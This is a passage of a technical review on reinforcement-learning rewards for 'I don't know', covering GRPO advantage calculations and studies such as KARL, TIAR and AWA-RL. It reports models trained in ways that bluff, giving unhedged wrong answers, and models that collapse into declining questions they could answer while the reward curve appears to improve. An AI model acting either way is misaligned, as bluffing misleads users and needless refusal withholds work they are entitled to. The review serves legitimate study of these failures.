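Software can also use the model's stated confidence on the reader's behalf, by hiding answers whose confidence falls below a threshold chosen for each use or by highlighting doubtful steps, as Wu and colleagues propose.

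## Does training without credit for "I don't know" teach bluffing?

The case for three-way rewards, and for rewarding accurate confidence, rests partly on the claim that the binary reward teaches models to bluff. Bluffing means giving a definite answer that is probably wrong without warning the reader. Training with the binary reward can push a model towards answering even though the reward itself favours neither a wrong answer nor "I don't know", since both get 0.

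### How answering wins

If a group of eight rollouts has one correct answer, one "I don't know" and six wrong answers, a binary reward gives a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven each get −0.38, so training discourages "I don't know" just as much as a wrong answer.

The advantages of the seven rollouts that answered add up to +0.38, while the one that abstained got −0.38. On balance, the update therefore favours answering over abstaining, even though six of the seven answers were wrong.

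The table gives the advantage of a single "I don't know" in a group of eight as the number of correct answers changes. The last column uses rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know", binary reward | "I don't know", three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 1 | 6 | −0.38 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | −1.00 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

No entry in the binary column can be positive, because an abstention always earns the lowest reward in its group. The model's tendency to abstain doesn't change on a problem it always fails, but it falls on any problem with a mixed group.

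Much of this pressure is reasonable. In the last row, the model could solve the problem and should have answered. The pressure becomes harmful if the habit of answering carries over to problems the model can't solve. It plausibly would, because "I don't know" is the same few words on every problem while wrong answers vary, so the penalties for abstaining all fall on one response. On problems the model always fails, the binary reward then doesn't restore abstention.

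Curriculum filtering probably strengthens the effect, because a lone abstention gets −1.00 instead of −0.38 in the half-correct groups that it favours.

Training with PPO instead of GRPO can discourage abstention even on problems the model always fails, until the critic learns to expect failure there.

Training can teach a model to stop abstaining only if the model sometimes abstains. The Granite model that Jha and colleagues used almost never abstained on maths problems before training, so a binary reward could hardly have taught it to stop.

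### What Kalai and colleagues prove, and what they argue

Kalai and colleagues argue more broadly that errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and that bluffing persists because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

The claim about pretraining rests on a theorem. Suppose someone uses a pretrained model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Then

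error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements the model could plausibly produce, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small too. A model that can't tell real birthdays from false ones must therefore produce many false ones.

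The theorem gives an estimate for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text is free of errors and includes many examples of "I don't know".

The theorem doesn't make bluffing inevitable after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never invent an answer, but it would be a poorly calibrated predictor of text.

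They also prove that abstaining never gives the highest expected score under binary grading, for the reason given with Chow's rule. The same is true of a binary training reward, but only if a correct answer exists. On an unsolvable problem, every response earns 0, so guessing earns no more than abstaining. If training makes a model bluff on such problems, the habit must come from elsewhere, for example solvable problems in the training set.

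The 2025 paper argues, but does not prove, that bluffing persists because of how models are tested. Developers use test scores to choose data, methods and models, so tests that reward guessing should lead to models that guess. The paper surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gives partial credit.

The 2026 paper illustrates the incentive with the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. This time the models got no information about scoring. On SimpleQA, the check lowered GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions but also lowered its correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The other three models lost accuracy too.

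This shows that accuracy is a poor guide to reliability, but not that developers have rejected such improvements because of accuracy scores. One of the paper's own examples suggests otherwise. GPT-5-mini scores slightly lower on SimpleQA than OpenAI's earlier o4-mini, which answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower score, so accuracy on this test can't have been decisive.

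### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how often models abstained before and after reinforcement learning. They trained four models with PPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains school-level word problems, SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and SUM contains competition problems that another model altered to make them unanswerable.

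After training, every model declined fewer questions on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the UMWP questions before training and 8% afterwards. No trained model declined more than 16% of any set, and in eight of the twelve cases the share was 1% or less.

The model trained in the ordinary way bluffed on one altered problem. Someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, so the erased number must be 7. The altered version omits that condition. The model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which is only one of the possible answers.

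Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these, and it still earned 0 on answerable problems. The table shows the results in per cent, without and with the replacement.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, declined | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
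| SelfAware, declined | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| SUM, declined | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| GSM8K, correct | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500, correct | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| AMC23, correct | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the four models learned to decline most unanswerable questions. The smallest learned little when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, but declined about 90% of unanswerable questions when that share rose to 30%.

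The training also reduced accuracy modestly. Across five maths tests and four models, accuracy fell in 14 of 20 cases and rose in one. The largest losses were on AMC23, which has only 40 questions, so the eight-point drop for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to about three questions. Accuracy fell further when the training set contained a larger share of unanswerable problems. When they made up half the set, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%. The accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from models abstaining too often.

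The setup limits what we can conclude about ordinary use. In every question, Shi and colleagues told the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer, which most users don't do. The grader also looked for that exact phrase in the box, so a response that explained what was missing but left the box empty would count as a failure to abstain. Part of the measured fall in abstention could therefore be a change in how the models expressed doubt.

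The high scores on SelfAware are also hard to interpret. The test used only the unanswerable questions from that set, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The study had no answerable factual questions for comparison.

Finally, all three sets test models on unsolvable problems. The extra training rewarded the models for noticing that a question had no answer, but never for declining a solvable problem that was too hard for them. A model could do well on these tests and still bluff on every solvable problem it can't yet solve.

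### Reasoning models and their predecessors

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested published models for the same effect. It combined 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some lack a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A response counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem, so the test doesn't depend on a fixed phrase. Another model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

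The best-known result compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One is a version of DeepSeek R1 built from Llama 3.3 70B, and the other is s1.1, built from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science questions. But both models learned to reason by imitating written solutions, so the comparison is evidence about reasoning training in general, not about binary rewards.

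A second, closer comparison uses Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training: imitation of examples, then training on preferred and rejected responses, then PPO with verifiable rewards. Abstention fell during the PPO stage, which used maths problems and instructions that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in the 70-billion-parameter version. But on questions with missing details, abstention fell most sharply during the imitation stage, before any training with verifiable rewards.

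Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. They told the models that a question might lack information and that they should abstain if it did. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, though this result came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning versions did better at answering. Reasoning training also improves answers, so the change in the gap between answering and abstaining performance overstates any loss of abstention.

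The models often seemed to detect the problem without acting on it. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain. We would expect this if training had weakened the habit of abstaining more than the ability to notice a reason to abstain.

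### Evidence that reasoning helps

Other evidence suggests that reasoning makes models better judges of their own answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models. Qwen3 did significantly better with its reasoning mode on than with it off. Non-reasoning models also improved when their prompts included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning, so the benefit seems to come from the reasoning itself and not from how the models were trained.

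Reasoning can improve a model's calibration even if the model has stopped abstaining. A model can accurately report, when asked, that an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and still give that answer without a warning when nobody asks. But reasoning doesn't make the binary reward harmless. In the RLCR experiments, all the models wrote out their reasoning, and training with the binary reward still made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions.

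More reasoning doesn't reliably increase abstention either. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one test and less often on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Training can also undo the damage. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO to train several reasoning models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. They rewarded appropriate abstention and penalized reasoning that continued after the model had determined whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. As in the hallucination tax study, about the same kind of reinforcement learning produced much more abstention once the training set included questions where abstaining was rewarded.

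### Deployed models in late 2026

Current models still bluff, some much more than others. In a November 2026 study, Sadi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the wrong answers from five open-weight models carried no hedge. The share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. They defined a hedge fairly narrowly, leaving out words such as "likely".

The models answered 98% of the complete questions. When the researchers removed the main subject, for example by asking "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming Geronimo, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or named the subject the model had assumed.

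Sadi and colleagues note that Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts this pattern, but they make no claim about its cause. They ran the models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to the same models with full reasoning.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models, including the leading proprietary ones, on 6,000 factual questions covering 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as 0. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

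The leading models now do much better, even though a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. Combined with the net scores, these figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and that Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and about 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Even so, it is more useful than Gemini 4 Carbon if a wrong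 answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Scoring has begun to change as well. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the company's overall ranking of models gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Under those weights, a model with 60% of its answers right and 5% wrong raises its score by answering another question, instead of declining, only if it has at least about a 60% chance of being right. Most of the ranking still comes from other tests.

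### Why the reward can't take all the blame

A deployed model's low abstention rate has many possible causes. Pretraining produces errors before any reinforcement learning begins. In Tülu 3, imitation alone reduced abstention on questions with missing details. Human raters may also favour confident answers, and a company's instructions to its model can change how often it abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention in ordinary and reasoning models just by describing in the prompt when a model shouldn't answer.

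Differences between deployed models are no easier to interpret. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 come from different companies and differ in far more than their rewards. Gemini's low hallucination rate could be due to credit for abstaining, if its developers gave any, but it could also be due to different training data or a different threshold for answering.

The hallucination tax study avoids some of these complications by testing the same models before and after training. But training could reduce abstention for reasons other than the reward, because the models also see thousands of problems that all have answers and practise finishing each one with a number in a box. Replacing 10% of those problems with unanswerable ones restored abstention without changing the reward on answerable problems, so the choice of problems caused at least part of the drop.

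To isolate the effect of the reward, a trainer has to keep the model, the questions and the algorithm fixed. The TruthRL experiments come closest to this. In a small Llama model, the binary reward eliminated abstention, while the three-way reward made it more common. This is good evidence that a binary reward can teach a small model to bluff, but it doesn't show how much of the bluffing in a leading commercial model comes from binary rewards.

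## Does credit for "I don't know" stop the model from learning?

A model that writes "I don't know" makes no attempt at the problem, so training has no solution to reinforce. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem. If it attempts the problem in every rollout, 7.7% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. If it abstains in nine rollouts out of ten, that falls to 0.8%, and the first success takes ten times as many rollouts on average. Credit for abstaining could therefore keep the model from learning to solve problems it would otherwise have learned to solve.

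### How abstention takes over

In a pilot study, *KARL* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions, with eight rollouts per question. Under a binary reward, abstention disappeared early and accuracy then rose steadily. Under a fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the model often ended up declining every question. Further runs tested three batch sizes (the number of questions per update). Accuracy fell early at all three, and at the smallest, 64, the model soon declined every question. At that point every advantage is zero and learning stops.

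To find the cause, *KARL* sorted the groups of responses that two models produced on two question sets. Only groups that mix abstentions with answers directly change how often a model abstains. Most of these mixed groups contained wrong answers but no correct ones, and such groups encourage abstention, as in TruthRL.

The collapse can look like progress. A model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an average reward of −0.4, while one that declines everything has an average of 0. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the reward curve therefore rises as the model stops answering.

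### Why paying less doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to pay less for abstaining. But as with penalties, GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the payment in groups of errors and abstentions. Suppose one rollout abstains and earns a, while seven are wrong and earn w, which is lower than a. Then:

- The abstention is 7(a − w)/8 above the mean.
- Each error is (a − w)/8 below the mean.
- The standard deviation is √7 × (a − w)/8.

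Dividing the first quantity by the third gives √7 ≈ 2.65. The difference a − w cancels, so the abstention gets the same advantage no matter how slightly its reward exceeds that of an error. Without the division, its advantage is 7(a − w)/8, which depends on the size of the reward.

The table compares three rewards for abstaining when a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each group of eight rollouts has one abstention, and the other seven are either all wrong or include one correct answer.

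| Reward for abstaining | All wrong, with division | One correct, with division | All wrong, no division | One correct, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +2.65 | −0.25 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | +2.65 | +0.90 | +0.44 | +0.31 |
| 0.9 | +2.65 | +1.61 | +0.79 | +0.66 |

With the division, the size of the credit for abstaining matters only when the group also contains a correct answer. At a credit of 0.05, one group with no correct answers pushes the model towards abstaining more strongly than ten groups with one correct answer each, combined, push it away.

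In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia and answer questions that need several facts, with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing. With that reward, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right, but it refused 99.9% of the test questions. The researchers had already removed training questions that the model failed in every trial attempt, so questions beyond the model's ability can't be the whole explanation.

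Che and colleagues describe the same cancellation at the other extreme. When one rollout answers and seven abstain, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only above 82% confidence, but in these groups the threshold is 50%. Once abstention is common, normalised training therefore encourages answers that the reward was meant to discourage. With TruthRL's penalty of 1, the intended threshold is already 50%, so this second distortion doesn't change it.

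### What happens without the division

Terven and colleagues left out the division in their reinforcement learning experiments and tested the resulting models at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. The four versions answered between 28% and 46% of TriviaQA questions on average, compared with 79% before training. Among the answers given, the error rate fell from 43% to between 22% and 31%. On NQ-Open, the share of questions answered fell from 57% to between 10% and 23%. The models abstained often, as high thresholds require, but they did not collapse into always abstaining.

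Che and colleagues also left out the division, and their models did collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token had to be either a signal that it would answer or a refusal, so they could measure the exact probability of answering. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three training runs.

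The hard questions caused this. When the researchers removed the reward signal from them and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. Che and colleagues prove that a model would settle close to Chow's rule if it could adjust its decision separately for each question. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to decline hard ones can also make it decline easy ones.

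The collapse is also hard to reverse. If s is the probability of answering, the reward's effect on the decision to answer is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only about 0.008 at s = 0.008. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model contains the same factor, so as the model stops answering, both lose their ability to bring it back.

Dynamic sampling doesn't help either, because the groups it discards had no effect anyway.

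### Withdrawing the credit after a success

KARL's own remedy is to pay for abstention only when the whole group fails. The rewards are:

| Group | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct answer | – | +1 | −1 |

In the first stage of training, half the questions use these rewards and half use a binary reward, under which groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect. This lets the model improve its answers before abstention becomes its main response. In the second stage, all the questions use the switching reward.

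The table gives results on NaturalQuestions for two models. Each cell gives the percentages correct, wrong and declined.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

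The paper says KARL reduces errors while improving accuracy, and for Llama it reports a gain of 4.0 points over the untrained model. Compared with binary training, however, KARL's rate of correct answers was 13.6 points lower and its rate of wrong answers was 27.0 points lower. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Llama answered correctly 7.8 points more often with KARL than with the fixed three-way reward, and wrongly 5.2 points more often. For Qwen, the increases were 14.4 and 19.1 points, so most of the extra answers were wrong. If one wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, the fixed reward worked better for Qwen.

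The switch itself probably contributed little to the improvement. It changes the normalised rewards only in groups with a correct answer. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six errors, the abstention gets −0.38 instead of +0.90. In a group with no correct answer, there are still two reward values, so an abstention among seven errors still gets +2.65 after normalisation. The Llama results for different first stages are consistent with this explanation.

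| First-stage questions with binary reward | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 42.4 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| 75% | 39.3 | 13.7 | 47.0 |
| 100% | 55.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 |

With the switching reward alone, the model did about as well as with the fixed reward. Most of the gain came from adding some binary training. The drop in accuracy at 75% is odd, because more binary training should make the model answer more often. It may be chance. At 100%, the model had stopped abstaining by the end of the first stage, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

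The length of the first stage also matters. As it grew from none of the training to all of it, correct answers rose from 36.0% to 50.6% and abstentions fell from 50.0% to 18.0%. So the schedule is partly another way to set how strongly training discourages abstaining.

### Small groups and false verdicts

KARL treats a question as beyond the model's knowledge if one group of sampled answers contains no correct one, which can happen by bad luck. *REIN* (2026), which uses a similar rule, cautions that this classification depends on the current model, the group size and the sampling settings, and does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

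The group size also affects the pass rate below which KARL's reward favours abstaining. Suppose a model abstains in one rollout and answers in all the others. Averaging the abstention's advantage over the possible numbers of correct answers gives this threshold. The table compares it with the Llama results on NaturalQuestions.

| Group size | Abstaining favoured below | Chance of no success in a full group of attempts at a 20% pass rate | Correct (%) | Declined (%) |
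|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 33% | 41% | 32.2 | 56.8 |
| 8 | about 22% | 17% | 42.7 | 40.6 |
| 16 | about 14% | 3% | 41.8 | 42.2 |

Groups of four led to much more abstention, as the calculation predicts, though *KARL* also attributes the increase to false verdicts. Increasing the group size from eight to 16 made little difference. With groups of eight, the threshold is well below the fixed reward's 50%, which would explain why KARL gives more correct answers and more wrong ones.

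Abstention can also make a false verdict more likely the next time, because the group contains fewer attempts that could reveal the model's ability. If a model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts abstains half the time, the chance that a group of eight responses contains no success rises from 17% to 43%. If it abstains nine times out of ten, the chance is 85%.

Training on difficult questions doesn't necessarily cause a collapse under KARL. When the training set contained only questions that the original Llama model answered correctly about 10% of the time, the trained model answered 43.0% of NaturalQuestions correctly and declined 38.6%, similar to the results with the standard set. When the training set contained only questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the trained model hardly learned to abstain, declining only 0.5%.

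### Matching the credit to the difficulty

Other methods vary the credit with the estimated difficulty of each question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from the fixed three-way reward and estimate the chance of success from the rollouts that attempt an answer:

p̂ = correct / (correct + wrong)

An attempt then earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, where p̂ is the fraction of attempts that succeed. They argue that an abstention should earn the opposite, 1 − 2p̂, because abstaining avoids the attempt's expected loss but gives up its expected gain. An abstention would therefore earn +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

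This doesn't change the confidence at which the model should answer. Abstaining earns more than attempting when 1 − 2p̂ > 2p̂ − 1, which happens when p̂ is below 1/2, just as with the fixed reward. Only the difference in reward between the two options changes, and it doubles.

Using the formula directly as a reward causes another problem, because credit for abstaining reduces how much the model learns from a rare success. Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. Suppose a group has one correct answer, one abstention and six errors, so p̂ = 1/7 and the abstention earns 0.71. The higher reward raises the group's mean, and the correct answer's advantage falls from +2.33 to +1.90. In their test, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower with this reward than with the fixed one.

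TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the fixed reward first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage. In the example, the correct answer keeps its +2.33 and the abstention gets 0.90 + 0.71 = +1.61. But in a group with one abstention and seven errors, the abstention gets +3.65 instead of +2.65, so TIAR pushes the model even harder towards abstention when no answer is correct.

Pan and colleagues report no collapse, but they trained for only 20 updates, so their results can't show what would happen in longer training. They measured abstention on AbstentionBench with an F1 score, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. With Llama, TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 data sets, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the fixed reward. These results come from a single training run and are too close to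 show that TIAR improves on the fixed reward.

Zhang and colleagues estimate difficulty before they train the model to abstain. Their method, AWA-RL, uses an earlier version of the search model to measure its success rate p on each question. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a refusal earns

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ − penalty

The lower limit of 0.05 keeps the model from giving up too easily on questions with a measured success rate near zero. Lowering the "courage factor" γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the reward for refusing. On a question with p = 0.2, a refusal earns 0.80 at γ = 1 but 0.28 at γ = 0.2, before any penalty. With the same change in γ, the success rate at which answering and refusing earn the same reward falls from 50% to about 25%.

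The penalty depends on how often the model refuses. Suppose the measured success rates imply that it should refuse 40% of a batch, but it refuses 70%. That is halfway from 40% to 100%, so the reward for refusing moves halfway from its base value to −1. A base reward of 0.45 would become about −0.28. If the model refuses too rarely, the reward rises.

This penalty probably prevents the collapse. Zhang and colleagues normalise the outcome rewards within each group, so in a group with only errors and refusals, any positive reward for refusing has the same effect, whatever its size. A negative reward reverses that effect. In a group of 15 errors and one refusal, it changes the refusal's normalised reward from +3.87 to −3.87.

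The table gives the average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals on three question sets. The model in the last column had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

| Reward for refusing | Without preparation | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3 / 49.0 / 1.7 | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.0 / 7.9 / 92.1 | 48.8 / 27.3 / 23.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9 / 29.5 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 27.9 / 19.2 |

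After imitation, AWA-RL reduced wrong answers by 15.7 points and correct answers by only 2.3 points, compared with training that gave no credit for refusing. It also gave about four points more correct answers than the fixed reward, with nearly the same number of errors. These are the best results among the three adaptive methods. However, they cover one model and one kind of task, and the γ of 0.2 was the best of several values.

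The fixed reward's results also depend heavily on the starting point. A prepared model succeeds more often, so it produces fewer groups in which refusing is the best result.

AWA-RL keeps the success rate for each question fixed while the model improves, so a question the model once failed keeps a high base reward for refusing even after the model can solve it. The penalty corrects only the average over a batch.

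### Two results for the same reward

*KARL* reran TruthRL's fixed three-way reward and found far more abstention than Wei and colleagues reported. Both papers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions without retrieved documents. The cells again give the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

| Training | Wei and colleagues | KARL |
|---|---|---|
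| None | 43.9 / 49.2 / 6.9 | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 |
| Binary reward | 47.4 / 52.6 / 0.0 | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | 43.8 / 30.9 / 25.3 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 |

The untrained models behaved similarly, so most of the difference must come from training or from how the two studies ran and graded the trained models. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and used NaturalQuestions only as a test, while *KARL* trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions. Pan and colleagues report that the TruthRL training set had 656 questions. If Wei and colleagues used the same set, *KARL* had far more opportunity to change the model's behaviour on this kind of question. The binary results fit this explanation, since accuracy rose by 17.6 points in *KARL* but only 3.5 in the original study.

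Wei and colleagues also let the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, while *KARL* required a direct answer of at most 64 tokens. Reasoning may help a model find an answer or recognize that it has one. *KARL* also counts any response containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, even if it includes a partial answer. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

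Declining 53.6% of the questions may not be excessive, since the threshold for answering is 50% and the untrained model got only 39% right overall. After training, about 75% of the answers it gave were correct. But the same model reached 56.3% accuracy when trained with a binary reward, so the three-way reward produced far fewer correct answers than it might have.

### Unable or unwilling?

That 21.4-point gap has at least three possible sources. The binary model may have learned things that the three-way model did not. The binary model also guesses on every question, and some guesses are right. And the three-way model may be declining questions it could answer correctly. To separate these sources, an evaluator has to make the three-way model answer the questions it declined.

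When Che and colleagues forced their collapsed models to answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was still right 94–97% of the time on the easier questions, although its median probability of answering them had fallen almost to zero. In this experiment, credit for abstaining taught the model to say "I don't know" to questions it could still answer correctly.

A milder version can spread to other tasks. After *KARL* trained Llama on NaturalQuestions with the fixed three-way reward, the model declined 28.1% of the problems in BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, up from 2.1% before training. Errors fell by 15.1 points, but correct answers also fell by 10.9, so the model was probably declining some problems it could previously solve. With KARL's own method, the model declined 11.3% of the problems, and correct answers fell by only 1.8 points.

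A model that stops answering may later start again. Che and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model, which stopped answering within ten updates and stayed that way for about 6,000. Between updates 6,300 and 7,900 it began to answer again, and its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, although the average reached only 0.65. This was a single run, and the smaller model showed no recovery in 8,000 updates. Most of the other experiments were far too short to show one.

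Che and colleagues recommend training the model to state its confidence instead, so that it keeps attempting every question.

When a model abstains on a problem, none of these studies tracks that individual problem long enough to see whether the model later solves it. *KARL* makes one pass through its training questions, so the model does not get a second try at a question it declines. Zhang and colleagues make five passes but report only averages. Che and colleagues train for much longer, but they track only questions the model could already answer.

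A trainer could test this by choosing problems that a model almost never solves and training two copies of the model, one with a binary reward and one with a three-way reward that gives credit for abstaining. At intervals, the trainer would make both copies attempt those problems without the option to abstain. If they solved equally many, the credit would only have made the model less willing to answer, but if the three-way copy solved fewer, the credit would have stopped it from learning.

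## Can a hard problem be told from an impossible one?

Rewarding "I don't know" can keep a model from learning to solve a problem only if the problem has a solution. Declining an unsolvable problem is right at every stage of training, but declining one that is merely out of reach may be right now and wrong a thousand updates later. A trainer who could tell the two kinds of problem apart would want to reward "I don't know" differently for each.

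A trainer can grade the answer "This problem has no solution" like any other, because its truth depends only on the problem. "I can't solve this" is about the model's current ability, so further training can make it false.

A contradiction or an exhaustive search can prove that a problem has no solution, while the evidence that a problem is out of a model's reach is a count of its failed attempts. Proofs of unsolvability can be hard to find, and no method works every time. For example, mathematicians showed in 1970 that no procedure can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has whole-number solutions. People who train models mostly avoid this difficulty by creating problems they know are unsolvable.

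### Building problems that have no answer

Peng and colleagues built a data set called UnsolvableQA, with 637 training problems and 899 test problems. A little under half of each set is unsolvable. The maths problems start from AIME questions:

1. A strong model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, solves the original question and writes out its reasoning.
2. It plans a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a step so that it breaks a basic rule of mathematics.
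3. A model writes a new question around this plan, in the style of the original.
4. DeepSeek-R1 looks for a contradiction without help. If it finds none, it reads the plan and judges again.
5. The question enters the data set only if the verdict is "unsolvable".

The second attempt in step 4 is a weak check, because a model that has just read where the contradiction should be may agree too easily. The researchers also checked the test questions by hand.

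The other problems are puzzles, for which a program can prove that no solution exists. In Game24, the task is to make 24 from a few given numbers, and the program tries every possible expression. For mazes, it blocks a junction and then searches to confirm that no route remains. The set also includes Hitori, a number-grid puzzle, and networks in which the solver must visit every point exactly once.

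### Two ways to decline

Their training method, UnsolvableRL, uses GRPO and gives the model separate phrases for the two claims.

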